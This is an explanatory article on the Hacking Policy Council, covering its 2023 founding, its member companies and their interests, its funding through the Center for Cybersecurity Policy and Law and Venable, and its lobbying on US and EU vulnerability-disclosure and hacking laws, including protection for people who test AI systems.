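# The Hacking Policy Council: founding, membership and structure since 2023

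## Why the council was formed and how it was launched

The Hacking Policy Council is a coalition of technology and security companies that lobbies governments for laws protecting people who look for security flaws in good faith, including flaws in AI systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (the Center), a Washington nonprofit set up by the law firm Venable, launched it on 13 April 2023. The council was still active as of November 2026. Its *What We Do* page listed six filings for the year, the latest dated 13 October, and named Bri Law as coordinator, who runs the council's daily business from the Center.

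### Finding, reporting and fixing a flaw

A security vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading other people's records. Fixing it usually means changing the code and installing that change, called a patch, on every affected machine. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it, so it matters who learns of it first. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it and, often, later to the public. When the firm Pen Test Partners found that Peloton, the exercise-bike maker, was exposing its riders' private data, it told the company. Peloton had fixed the flaws by the time the researchers published their findings in May 2021, according to New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime*.

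Some researchers probe systems on their own initiative. Others do penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, though many forbid the finder to publish anything about them, as TechTarget's *Hacking Policy Council launches, aims to improve bug disclosure* noted. AI models now do some of the searching as well. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reported that British government departments had tested frontier models this way.

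AI red teaming means testing an AI system with hostile or unusual inputs to find security flaws or other harmful behaviour. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts for this work. The council's stated goals now mention AI red teaming, though its launch announcement did not.

Good-faith security research is testing a system for flaws in order to get them fixed, while avoiding harm. System owners can find it hard to distinguish from a criminal attack, because researchers and attackers look for the same flaws and differ in their intent and what they do afterwards. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide from the disclosure project disclose.io, treats this resemblance as the central difficulty for system owners and police. Some companies play down the reports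 they get, and others sue for hacking or copyright infringement, according to Axios' *Legal and lobbying aid arrives for cybersecurity researchers*. Tim Willis, who headed Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, told reporters at the launch that some companies send threatening letters because they believe they are under attack. He said others send them to keep findings quiet, according to The Record's *Cybersecurity firms to launch legal support fund, advocacy group for ethical hackers*.

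### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the 2022 charging policy

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Broadly, it punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A researcher who tests someone else's website without permission may violate it, whatever their motive.

The Act also lets private parties sue. According to Rapid7 (2021), a security company that was proposing changes to the Act, a claimed "loss" of more than $5,000 is enough to bring a lawsuit. Rapid7 thought threats of such suits were much more common than federal prosecutions of researchers, though this was an estimate rather than a count.

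On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must do so in a manner designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher's findings must also be used primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research. The policy also required prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act.

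It is unclear how much the Justice Department's revised charging policy changed. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said the department had "never been interested in prosecuting" good-faith security research, and Mondaq's legal commentary *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* said it was unclear how far the department's approach would shift. Lawyers continued to advise caution. The guidelines did not give researchers a defence in court or protect them from civil suits, as the journalist Brian Krebs wrote in a piece that Dissent (2022) excerpted in *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?*. They also did not bind state prosecutors, whose hacking laws tend to be broader than the federal one, according to CyberScoop's *New hacker advocacy group seeks to protect work of security researchers*.

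The people behind the launch repeatedly cited a case from Missouri. Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, discovered that a website of the state's education department left the Social Security numbers of teachers, administrators and counselors vulnerable to exposure. The newspaper published an article about it in 2021. Governor Mike Parson threatened to prosecute and, according to The Record, spent months going after Renaud. *New Policy Group Wants to Improve Cybersecurity Disclosure, Support Researchers* (Schwartz, 2023) reports that state prosecutors eventually declined to file charges. A promise of restraint from federal prosecutors would not have helped Renaud, because the threat came from a state governor.

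Civil suits have stopped researchers from presenting their findings. In 2008 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued three Massachusetts Institute of Technology students who had found weaknesses in its fare cards, and a judge barred them from presenting the work at the DEF CON security conference.

Legal protection for security researchers varied abroad. In February 2023, Belgium became the fourth European country to create a legal route for reporting flaws, after the Netherlands, France and Lithuania. In Poland, the train maker Newag later sued members of the hacking group Dragon Sector, who had exposed software in its trains that obstructed outside repair, and the repair company that had brought them in. The two claims totalled more than $3 million, according to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*.

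In 2023, the evidence on how often security researchers faced legal threats was largely anecdotal, and it is still thin. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Most respondents who received legal threats did not retract or change their work, but 44% of all respondents said fear of threats, from lawyers or from criminals, had affected what they did. Doe and Whittaker recruited through their own sites and social media, and they warn that people who had been threatened were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may well be lower.

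For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in Britain or the United States, who discussed 130 projects and incidents. Because they chose people who had already faced legal risk, their study can show how it affects research but not how common it is.

### Reports to governments before a fix exists

Google gave new and proposed laws on vulnerability disclosure as a reason for forming the council. In *New initiatives to reduce the risk of vulnerabilities and protect researchers*, its head of security policy, Snyder (2023), wrote that governments were for the first time passing and proposing laws that required companies to disclose vulnerabilities to them privately. In a white paper published the same day, Google pointed to new rules in China and to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, then a draft law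 on the security of digital products. Legal threats to researchers were an older grievance and do not explain why the companies organised in 2023.

The European draft would have required software publishers to report unpatched flaws within 24 hours of someone exploiting them, according to an open letter from security experts, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*. Press coverage of the launch described a somewhat broader duty to report any flaw within 24 hours. The founders' main objection applied to the narrower duty too, since a fix can easily take longer than a day.

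Harley Geiger, the Venable lawyer who was the council's first coordinator, said the result would be "a rolling list of software and vulnerabilities" in the hands of perhaps dozens of agencies. He worried that it would leak to foreign adversaries. A running list of unpatched flaws across many products would be a more valuable target for spies than a single flaw, and each agency with a copy would give them another place to steal it from. Users of the software could not protect themselves by patching, because no patch would exist yet. The digital rights group EFF, which joined the experts' letter later in 2023, added that the governments receiving the reports might use the flaws in their own attacks.

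Geiger also complained that the draft did not distinguish good-faith researchers from criminals. Under that wording, a researcher's harmless test might count as exploitation and trigger the 24-hour deadline. In its white paper, Google also objected to rules that make researchers tell the government before telling the vendor. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, similarly thought an incident-reporting rule proposed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission could make unfixed flaws public.

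The argument was a prediction, since neither the Center's announcement nor Google's white paper named a government list of this kind that had already leaked. Early notice also has some value, because an agency that knows attackers are using a flaw can warn other likely victims. Attackers do move quickly. In March 2026 they were exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a software tool, within 20 hours of the public advisory, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a disclose.io newsletter. That speed is equally a reason to warn people early and to keep the details among very few people until a patch is ready. The founders wanted confidentiality to take priority over early warning.

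### The launch in April 2023

Geiger told TechTarget that the members had been meeting for several weeks before the council was announced and had already begun talking to governments. The council's list of its work begins with two filings from that period.

On 17 March 2023, the council wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes a widely used cybersecurity framework and was planning a new version of it. The *Joint Response to National Institute of Standards and Technology Request for Comment* (2023) urged NIST to keep an item, added in 2018, on receiving and handling vulnerability reports. On 31 March the council made recommendations on the disclosure requirements in the European draft, and by the launch it had met EU officials about them.

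The public announcement came on 13 April, with a press event. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2023) named six founding members:

- Bugcrowd, HackerOne and Intigriti, which run bug bounty programmes for other organisations
- Luta Security, the company of the disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris
- Google
- Intel

Others have joined since.

Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, argued for a new body because no existing group focused *primarily* on hackers. She joked to CyberScoop that "there are advocacy groups for reptile owners but not hackers," which slightly overstates the gap. *Advocacy and Activism*, a list kept by disclose.io, records that EFF published a statement on copyright law and security research in 2021, with disclose.io among the signers. Rapid7 had also been working on the hacking statute.

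The founders, though, set up a group of companies that hire hackers, pay them or receive their reports, and the companies' interests will not always match the hackers'. Axios asked who would speak for such a scattered community, and Geiger answered that the council would focus on community engagement so that hackers felt properly represented. The companies also had more practical reasons to join. HackerOne (2023) quoted its chief executive, Marten Mickos, as saying that membership would strengthen the company's message and get it to policymakers faster.

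Eric Goldstein, then executive assistant director for cybersecurity at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency responsible for protecting civilian networks, spoke at the event in support of the general aim of protecting researchers. He argued that either a good-faith or a bad-faith actor will find any given flaw, and that at present "this deck is stacked in the opposite direction" because criminals work under few constraints while honest researchers face barriers and fear. He called good-faith hackers "heroes" and cited the 2022 charging policy as progress, but said more remained to be done. His reported remarks did not address the founders' objection to telling governments about unpatched flaws, which would have been a more awkward subject for a government agency.

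### The Security Research Legal Defense Fund

On the same day, the Center announced a second body, the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which helps individuals pay for a lawyer, while the council tries to change the law for everyone. Geiger coordinated both at the start, but the Center planned the fund as a standalone charity with its own board. The fund's first directors were Jim Dempsey of the University of California, Berkeley, Kurt Opsahl of the Filecoin Foundation and Amie Stepanovich of the Future of Privacy Forum.

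Google provided the seed money but did not disclose the amount. It also offered to quadruple-match any rewards from its bug bounty programme that researchers donated to the fund. Applicants must show financial need and good faith, and the board votes on each case. The fund does not represent anyone itself.

The US tax authorities recognised the charity in December 2023, according to Holdings' profile *Security Research Legal Defense Fund Inc*, which lists annual revenue of about $337,000 and assets of about $323,000. The charity has since accepted money from cryptocurrency donors earmarked for researchers in that field. Those researchers must follow a safe harbor agreement, which protects them from legal action if they meet its conditions, as Dark Reading's *Legal Defense Fund Covers Crypto Hacks* explains.

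The fund has helped, for example, three computer science students in Malta. In October 2022 they and a lecturer found flaws in FreeHour, a scheduling app popular with students there, and reported them to its developers. They then faced criminal charges under Malta's Computer Misuse Act. The students eventually received a pardon, and in 2025 the fund gave them $20,000 towards their legal costs, as BusinessNow.mt's *American security research fund awards $20,000 grant to Maltese student hackers* reported. The fund's assets would cover about sixteen grants of that size, but a single long trial could use up a good part of them.

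On 18 March 2026 the board of the Security Research Legal Defense Fund grew from three members to five. *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board* (Ellis, 2026) announced that Casey Ellis and Jen Ellis had joined Opsahl (the president), Dempsey and Geiger. Stepanovich was no longer on the board. The fund is a separate charity, but some of its board members have ties to the council. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, sits on the council's advisory committee, Jen Ellis is on the board of the Center, and Geiger ran the council when it began.

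## The Center, Venable and the people who run the council

The council is one of eight coalitions that the Center listed on its website in October 2026, and the Center in turn pays Venable to manage it. Venable, a law firm headquartered in Washington, had more than 850 professionals when it announced that Harley Geiger was joining (Venable, 2022). Besides legal work such as litigation, it advises clients on legislation and regulation, partly through people who used to work in government.

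### From the law firm to the council

Ari Schwartz joined Venable in October 2015 as managing director of cybersecurity services. He had been senior director for cybersecurity at the White House, where he coordinated policy on defending computer networks (Venable, 2015). In February 2016 a group of security companies formed what is now the Cybersecurity Coalition. Venable's *Cybersecurity Services*, a page advertising the firm's work to clients, described the coalition, using an older name for it, as "a single voice in influencing government policy."

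Venable set up the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law in early 2017, slightly after the Center's first coalition was formed. The Center says it began "within Venable LLP's Cybersecurity Services group" while also calling itself an independent organisation. It is legally separate from Venable, with its own board and tax returns, but depends heavily on the firm in its daily work.

The Center is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. These organisations pay no income tax on their main activities and can lobby much more freely than charities, but donors cannot deduct gifts to them. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund is a separate corporation and a 501(c)(3) charity.

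The council does not appear to be a legal entity. The Center lists it among its initiatives, and the council's own page mentions no corporation, tax status or officers. Bishop Fox's *Harley Geiger*, an undated biography on a security company's website, calls the council "a trade association." The label fits what the council does, since companies join it to pursue shared interests with governments, but it is weak evidence of a separate legal form. The Center also uses such labels loosely, calling the Better Identity Coalition an initiative on one page and "a nonprofit organization" on another. If the council is only an initiative, any contract with a member company is presumably with the Center.

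### The Center's income and its payments to Venable

As a tax-exempt body, the Center must file a public annual return, Form 990. ProPublica's *Center For Cybersecurity Policy And Law* reproduces the main figures for 2019 to 2023. Revenue rose from about $1.8 million to $3.2 million over that period. Civic Intelligence's *Venable LLP* lists the payments nonprofits report making to the firm, including the Center's from 2020 onwards.

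| Year | Center's revenue | Center's expenses | Paid to Venable | Venable's share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,173,500 | $2,099,730 | $1,758,912 | 84% |
| 2021 | $2,321,047 | $2,309,520 | $1,903,858 | 82% |
| 2022 | $3,057,764 | $2,243,008 | $1,817,298 | 81% |
| 2023 | $3,215,699 | $3,613,792 | $2,725,095 | 75% |

The Center paid Venable about $8.2 million over the four years, or 80% of its spending, and described the payments as management fees. None of the other 21 nonprofits in Civic Intelligence's collection reported paying Venable as much, although the collection leaves out the firm's corporate clients. The Center reported no salaries from 2019 to 2022 and $7,840 in 2023. The management fees probably pay for the Venable staff who run the Center and its coalitions, though the figures do not break the fees down by person or task.

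Venable's fees rose by about $908,000 in 2023, the year the council began, while the Center's revenue grew by only 5%. The Center ended that year with a loss of about $398,000. The accounts do not divide spending among the coalitions, so they do not show whether the council contributed to the higher fees or the loss. Intellispect's *Center For Cybersecurity Policy And Law* reproduces the 2023 return's description of the Center's activities, which covers the Cybersecurity Coalition, the Better Identity Coalition and two smaller projects but omits the council. The Center may have reused older text.

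The returns also give little detail about where the money comes from. In 2023 the Center reported no membership dues or donations and classed 99.7% of its revenue as payment for services, which probably includes fees from coalition members. At the end of the year it also had about $2.3 million in deferred revenue, meaning income it had recorded for work it had yet to do, which would fit annual fees billed in advance. The amount a company pays to belong to the council is not public.

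The same return lists only $28,825 in lobbying fees, which probably understates how much of the Center's work aims to influence governments. US tax law generally counts attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, but not comments to an agency on its draft rules, and the council's work includes many such comments.

### The Center's staff and board

Schwartz is the Center's executive director and Venable's managing director of cybersecurity services and policy, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Ari Schwartz*, as of December 2025. CSIS's *Ari Schwartz*, a biography from a Washington research institute, adds that he coordinates the Cybersecurity Coalition. He therefore runs the Center and leads the part of Venable where it began. He has an obvious reason to want both to do well, but their interests could diverge when the Center decides how much to pay Venable.

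Bri Law, the council's coordinator as of November 2026, holds a similar set of posts. In April 2026, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Bri Law* listed her as deputy coordinator of both the Center and the Cybersecurity Coalition, and as a senior project manager for cybersecurity services at Venable. The Center's team page had listed her as its deputy director in November 2025. Before joining the Center, she assisted the White House official who coordinated cybersecurity policy under President Obama and held a legal administrative job at the Justice Department.

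A board oversees the Center. In November 2025 the Center's team page listed six members:

- David Hoffman, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Duke University and formerly a senior lawyer at Intel
- Sam Curry, chief information security officer at the security company Zscaler
- Jen Ellis, founder of the consultancy NextJenSecurity
- Lorrie Faith Cranor, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's security and privacy institute
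- Alexander Niejelow, chief executive of Hilco Global Cyber Advisors
- Eric Wenger, who leads government affairs work on technology policy at Cisco

The 2023 return lists Hoffman as chairman, Curry as secretary and Ellis as treasurer. The Center paid none of the six and reported one hour of work a week for each. Hoffman may have left since. By May 2026 the Center's website no longer had a page for him and had added one for David Alfred, but the pages could have changed for other reasons.

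None of the six had a job at Venable on that list, which supports the Center's claim to independence. However, Duke University publishes the outside activities that its professors report for themselves or their immediate family, and Hoffman's entry includes the Center, Venable and Intel, one of the council's founding members. The entry gives no amounts or dates and does not imply any wrongdoing, but it means that the chairman of the body paying Venable, or a relative, had some tie of their own to the firm.

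The board's authority over the council is unclear. A corporation's board normally has final authority over its budget and staff, which would include those of an initiative that is not a separate legal entity. But the Center has not published rules on whether the board approves the council's positions or the member companies decide them among themselves.

According to Civic Intelligence's copy of the legal defense fund's 2024 return, members vote on "the Center's budget," although the fund is a different organisation. Someone may have copied the sentence from the Center's own return. If so, the Center's members vote on its budget, but that would not show how the council makes decisions.

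### Geiger as the first coordinator

Geiger had worked on hacking law for about a decade before the council existed. As a senior lawyer on the staff of Representative Zoe Lofgren, he drafted Aaron's Law, according to the entry *Harley Geiger* in InfoconDB, a database of security conference talks. The bill, which Congress never passed, would have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It was named after Aaron Swartz, a programmer who killed himself in 2013 while facing charges under the Act. Geiger was also advocacy director at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

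He then ran public policy and government affairs at Rapid7, according to *Harley Geiger*, a speaker biography from the PCI Security Standards Council. There he pressed companies to adopt vulnerability disclosure and argued for legal protection for researchers, which are two of the Hacking Policy Council's main aims. Rapid7 published its 2021 proposals for changing the hacking statute while he was there.

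On 3 October 2022 Venable announced that he had joined its eCommerce and Privacy Group as counsel. In the announcement, Schwartz said the hiring would strengthen the firm "as our clients' cybersecurity needs continue to evolve." The council launched six months later. Venable may have hired him with such a council in mind, but the announcement did not mention one.

The Center has not published a job description for the coordinator, so the best guide to the work is what Geiger did. He spoke for the council to reporters at the launch and explained its objections to the European draft law. He also discussed its subjects with people outside the security industry. In October 2023, he and HackerOne's Ilona Cohen gave a talk to the payment card industry on how an organisation should respond when a hacker reports a serious flaw. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, he was still leading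 the Hacking Policy Council in September 2024, when he spoke to the same industry about responding to security incidents.

Geiger did this while practicing law. According to Bishop Fox, he advised large companies and small startups on vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and AI red teaming, and helped companies and trade groups argue their case to governments. The two jobs overlapped considerably. A lawyer who helps companies comply with disclosure rules will know which ones cause trouble in practice, which helps when commenting on draft rules. He will also tend to see the rules from the companies' side, which matters because the council promised at its launch to represent hackers properly.

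### The change of coordinator

In September 2025 the council's page still listed Geiger, but by 14 November 2026 it listed Law as coordinator. The Center does not seem to have announced the change, and neither the exact date nor the reason is public. Law's April 2026 biography did not mention the council, so she may have taken over after that, or the Center may have been slow to update the biography.

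Geiger's current post is not public either. He signed the legal defense fund's tax return as treasurer on 12 August 2025 and was still on its board in March 2026.

Geiger, the former coordinator, is a lawyer who has specialised in hacking law and helped write a bill to change the main hacking statute. The biography of Law, who now runs the council's daily work, describes project management and policy work instead. The council may still have enough legal advice, since Venable has plenty of lawyers.

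### One staff for several coalitions

The Center's staff had worked on vulnerabilities before the council was formed. In 2018 the Center started a project on how to disclose hardware flaws, and in September 2021 it held the first workshop of a Vulnerability Management Coalition. The council brought in a new set of companies and put more emphasis on protecting researchers.

Four of the Center's other coalitions show how widely it has applied the same model. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2025) described what each of them did that year:

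- The Cybersecurity Coalition, the oldest, works on cybersecurity policy in general. Its European working group made six filings, and it hosted conferences in Brussels and Washington.
- The Better Identity Coalition, launched in early 2018, wants better ways of proving who someone is online. It sent comments to US financial regulators and testified to Pennsylvania legislators about driver's licences held on a phone.
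- The Coalition to Reduce Cyber Risk, which dates from 2019, tries to get governments to adopt similar, risk-based rules. It dealt with more than 40 officials across Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.
- The DigiAmericas Alliance brings together security professionals in Latin America. It published four reports and held nine events. The Center gives its launch as 2022 on one page and 2023 on another.

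The Center counted more than 25 white papers and filings across all its coalitions in 2025 and credited the council with at least seven. That is perhaps a quarter of the total, although joint filings could make that share inexact. The council also helped lead a workshop on a code of practice for AI security and a symposium, EdProtect, where students and researchers found more than 30 vulnerabilities.

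A handful of companies can join a structure like this much faster than they can build one. The council did not have to incorporate, find an office or recruit staff before starting work, and it sent its first two filings to governments before its public launch. It could also draw on people who had worked in the White House and Congress and knew how officials draft rules. A bug bounty company with a small policy team would struggle to pay for all this alone. Sharing the structure also makes it easy for the council to file jointly with the Cybersecurity Coalition when their members agree.

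The council has to share its staff's attention. Law coordinates it while also holding senior posts in the Center and the Cybersecurity Coalition and a job at Venable. The arrangement also gives Venable a financial interest in keeping the coalitions going, even if they are no longer useful to their members. The main check on this is an unpaid board whose members each put in about an hour a week. There is no evidence that Venable has abused its position, and US trade associations often hire outside firms to manage them.

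The council publishes no fees, budget or voting rules, which makes its positions harder to judge. An outsider cannot tell whether Google, which could easily fund the whole council, has the same say as a small bug bounty company such as Intigriti, or whether one member's objection can stop a filing.

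## Which companies belong and what they have at stake

Public lists show that eight companies have joined the council since April 2023, and seven were probably still members in November 2026. All of them benefit when researchers face less legal risk, but some make money by finding researchers for other companies, while others make the products that researchers test.

### Members and advisers

The Center does not publish when members join or leave. The table combines the April 2023 launch announcement from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2023), the council's own page as of November 2026, and a list that Cybersecurity Dive published in July 2025, when the council wrote to Congress about a law on sharing threat information.

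| Company | Joined | On the July 2025 list | Adviser in April 2023 | Adviser in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | April 2023 (founder) | Yes | Casey Ellis | Casey Ellis |
| Google | April 2023 (founder) | Yes | Charley Snyder | Charley Snyder |
| HackerOne | April 2023 (founder) | Yes | Ilona Cohen | Ilona Cohen |
| Intel | April 2023 (founder) | Yes | Amit Elazari | Katie Noble |
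| Intigriti | April 2023 (founder) | Yes | None | Marilyn Vandermarliere |
| Luta Security | April 2023 (founder) | No | Katie Moussouris | None |
| Trend Micro | September 2023 | Yes | Not yet a member | Brian Gorenc |
| Microsoft | Between April 2023 and July 2025 | Yes | Not yet a member | Rob Spiger |

Microsoft's joining date is not public, but it probably joined after Trend Micro, a security software company. In Trend Micro's press release of 14 September, *Cybersecurity leader brings global threat intelligence to industry consortium* (2023), Geiger welcomed the company as the council's "newest member." The release named Google and Intel as fellow members, and would probably have named Microsoft too if Microsoft had already joined.

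Luta Security's membership is less clear. The company is missing from the July 2025 list and no longer has an adviser, but disclose.io's *Advocacy and Activism* still lists it as a member. That page also lists Microsoft and has entries up to February 2026, so it is not simply a copy of the founders' list, but someone may have added the newcomers without removing Luta. Luta may also still belong but have no adviser, as Intigriti did at the launch. A departure seems more likely, though neither the company nor the council appears to have announced one.

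Rapid7 is on none of these lists. Its main link to the council is Geiger, who worked at Rapid7 when the company filed joint comments on copyright law with Bugcrowd and HackerOne.

The council does not appear to have added a member since July 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) mentions no new members, and the seven advisers on the council's page in November 2026 match the seven companies on the July 2025 list. This evidence is fairly weak, since a company could have joined without an announcement, as Microsoft seems to have done.

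The advisory committee has grown from five people to seven, with one from each company. Cohen, Ellis and Snyder remain from the original five. Elazari was Intel's head of cybersecurity policy before she co-founded OpenPolicy, which offers policy and lobbying services, according to GSpeakers' *Amit Elazari*. She was at OpenPolicy by April 2024, when the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) listed her as a panelist for the company.

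Cohen and Snyder came to the committee from policy jobs, and the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists Spiger as a member of Microsoft's cybersecurity policy team. Gorenc was Trend Micro's vice president of threat research when the company joined.

### Companies that sell access to researchers

Bugcrowd, HackerOne and Intigriti connect organisations with outside hackers. HackerOne's *Submission to Horizon 2 Consultation* (2025), written for the Australian government, describes a platform that combines AI with "the largest community of security researchers." A business like this needs hackers willing to look for flaws and organisations willing to pay them.

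The council wants better legal protection for security research, which would let more people do it without fear of a lawsuit. It also wants governments to encourage organisations to accept vulnerability reports, and more organisations would then need help handling them.

HackerOne was quite open about the second benefit in its launch announcement, where it said it would use the council to educate businesses and policymakers about disclosure programmes, penetration testing and bug bounties. It cited its own survey, in which 64% of organisations admitted to a culture of "security through obscurity," or relying on secrecy to keep attackers away. The organisations whose culture HackerOne wants to change are also potential customers.

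Bugcrowd's Dave Gerry made a similar case in SiliconANGLE's *New initiatives seek to promote favorable environment for good-faith security research* (2023). He said that hackers could help organisations make up for "their lack of in-house talent," and Bugcrowd sells roughly that service.

Intigriti, which is based in Antwerp, called itself the council's "sole EU representative" (Intigriti, 2023). Its chief hacking officer, Inti De Ceukelaire, spoke at the launch about disclosure in Europe. Its chief executive, Stijn Jans, said membership fitted the company's aim of protecting researchers and raising awareness of "the crowd security space," which is Intigriti's own market. The small company had good reason to join a group in Washington, because the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act was one of the council's first subjects.

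Disclosure programmes can benefit the public as well as the companies that run them. But the platforms are not neutral judges of whether governments should require these programmes or how much organisations should spend on them.

### Companies that receive reports or buy flaws

Google, Intel and Microsoft receive reports about flaws in their own products. They want researchers to come to them first and give them time to release a patch. Laws that make them tell governments about unpatched flaws take away some of their control over who learns of those flaws and when.

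This interest also appears in the council's work on the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to set norms for hacking tools. In *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* (November 2025), the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law criticized the code for governments because it did not require them to notify vendors when they buy or exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the vendor has not had a chance to fix. Notification would help the large vendors repair their products and protect the people who use them. Researchers who sell flaws to governments would probably lose money, because a flaw is worth much less to a spy agency once a patch exists.

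Google sends vulnerability reports as well as receiving them, because its Project Zero team looks for flaws in other companies' products. HackerOne named both Google and Microsoft as customers in April 2023, so it would have a commercial reason not to press them too hard in a dispute with hackers.

Trend Micro's stake is different because its Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, including flaws in other companies' products, and reports them to the vendors. Researchers can therefore get paid even if the product's maker offers no reward. Trend Micro calls the initiative the world's largest "vendor-agnostic" bug bounty programme. The initiative has also pressed vendors to be more open about vulnerabilities and to release better patches. On those questions, Trend Micro is often closer to the researchers than to large vendors such as Google, Intel and Microsoft.

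### Shared interests and their limits

In August 2024 the council and a group of academic AI researchers lobbied the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Geiger represented the council, and Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre represented the academics. An existing exemption covered security research, but it might not have protected someone who tested an AI system for bias or other harmful output.

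The Hacking Policy Council's 2024 memorandum *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* cites an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said that fear of legal risk was discouraging research that tests AI systems. The letter is decent evidence of widespread worry, but it does not show how many projects people dropped. Google, a council member, develops AI models, so the council was asking for legal protection for people who might test a member's systems.

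The proposed exemption would still have left AI companies with a lot of control:

- It would not have changed their terms of service, or their ability to enforce those terms and use technical restrictions.
- Researchers who did not lawfully own the machine running the AI system would have needed authorisation from its owner or operator. Most people who test a chatbot are using someone else's machines.
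- Researchers could still have faced claims under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The memorandum gives the example of a researcher who found and disclosed that an image generator readily produced copyrighted images. The model's owner banned the researcher's account, then the accounts the researcher opened to replace it. The proposed exemption might have removed one legal threat, but the owner could still have closed every account.

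The council did not necessarily write the text to protect its members. According to the memorandum, its main safeguards repeat those in existing exemptions, and the council may have thought that familiar wording was most likely to succeed. The academics also supported the proposal. Even so, it was a compromise that a large AI vendor could accept fairly easily.

The bounty platforms and independent researchers may also want different kinds of protection. HackerOne offers companies a standard safe harbor statement for hackers in their programmes. In January 2026 it added a voluntary framework for AI research, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026). These promises help only researchers who find flaws at companies that have adopted them.

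A defence written into law would also cover that person and make it easier for researchers to work without a platform. That may not be in the platforms' interest, but they have supported legal change anyway. Bugcrowd wrote that the council would step up its work with lawmakers in 2025 on protection for ethical hackers.

### The dispute over publication

Researchers and companies disagree most clearly about whether the person who finds a flaw may publish it. Both usually have reasons to keep the details secret until a patch exists, but many bug bounty programmes forbid publication even after the company has fixed the flaw.

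According to TechTarget, these bans are controversial because researchers cannot take credit for their work and the public does not learn about serious problems. Credit matters to freelancers because published findings help them win their next job. Publication also lets other companies check whether they have made the same mistake. A researcher who has agreed to stay silent cannot threaten to publish if the company takes a year to fix the flaw or never fixes it.

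On 11 April 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme that banned researchers from publishing what they submitted. The next day, Moussouris told TechTarget that the decision was "shortsighted" and served neither OpenAI nor the public. When the council launched on 13 April, its founding members included her company as well as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which both let customers run private programmes with nondisclosure terms.

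Cohen, answering for HackerOne, agreed that publication was useful and that hackers wanted recognition. She said HackerOne always advised its customers to be as transparent as possible and to publish flaws when doing so would benefit the wider internet. But some organisations and industries were more comfortable with this than others, she said, and "building toward security maturity is a journey." HackerOne wanted policies that would teach organisations the benefits of publication and encourage them to allow it.

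Cohen's argument has some merit. A nervous company might refuse to open a programme if it had to let hackers publish, and a secret report that leads to a fix is better for users than no report. But this justifies nondisclosure only if companies become more open over time, and she gave no figures on how many had. HackerOne can also keep charging customers that never become more open.

In the same article, Bugcrowd's Ellis wrote more bluntly that "secrecy is brittle," though he added that transparency was not yet the norm. Both platforms favoured openness in principle while offering their customers secrecy. Google went a little further that week by committing to tell the public whenever someone exploits a flaw in its products, but the commitment does not give researchers a right to publish.

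The council's stated goals do not mention nondisclosure terms. Two of the four goals concern the law, but a rule that stops prosecutors from charging a hacker would not release the hacker from nondisclosure terms in a contract with a company. Another goal is to improve how organisations work with researchers, so the council could recommend that bounty programmes allow publication after a fix. That would mean criticising an option that at least two of its members were selling in 2023. The platforms and OpenAI may have changed their terms since then.

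Moussouris, the adviser who had criticised such a ban most directly, is no longer on the committee. No public evidence connects her absence with this dispute.

### Who is missing from the lists

All eight members on the lists are companies, and none are independent researchers or civil society groups. The lists also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI models. Google and Microsoft build models too, so the council has members with experience defending AI systems, but it cannot speak for the whole AI industry. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic would give the council more influence over the terms that outside testers work under, and add two more members whose own products those testers examine.

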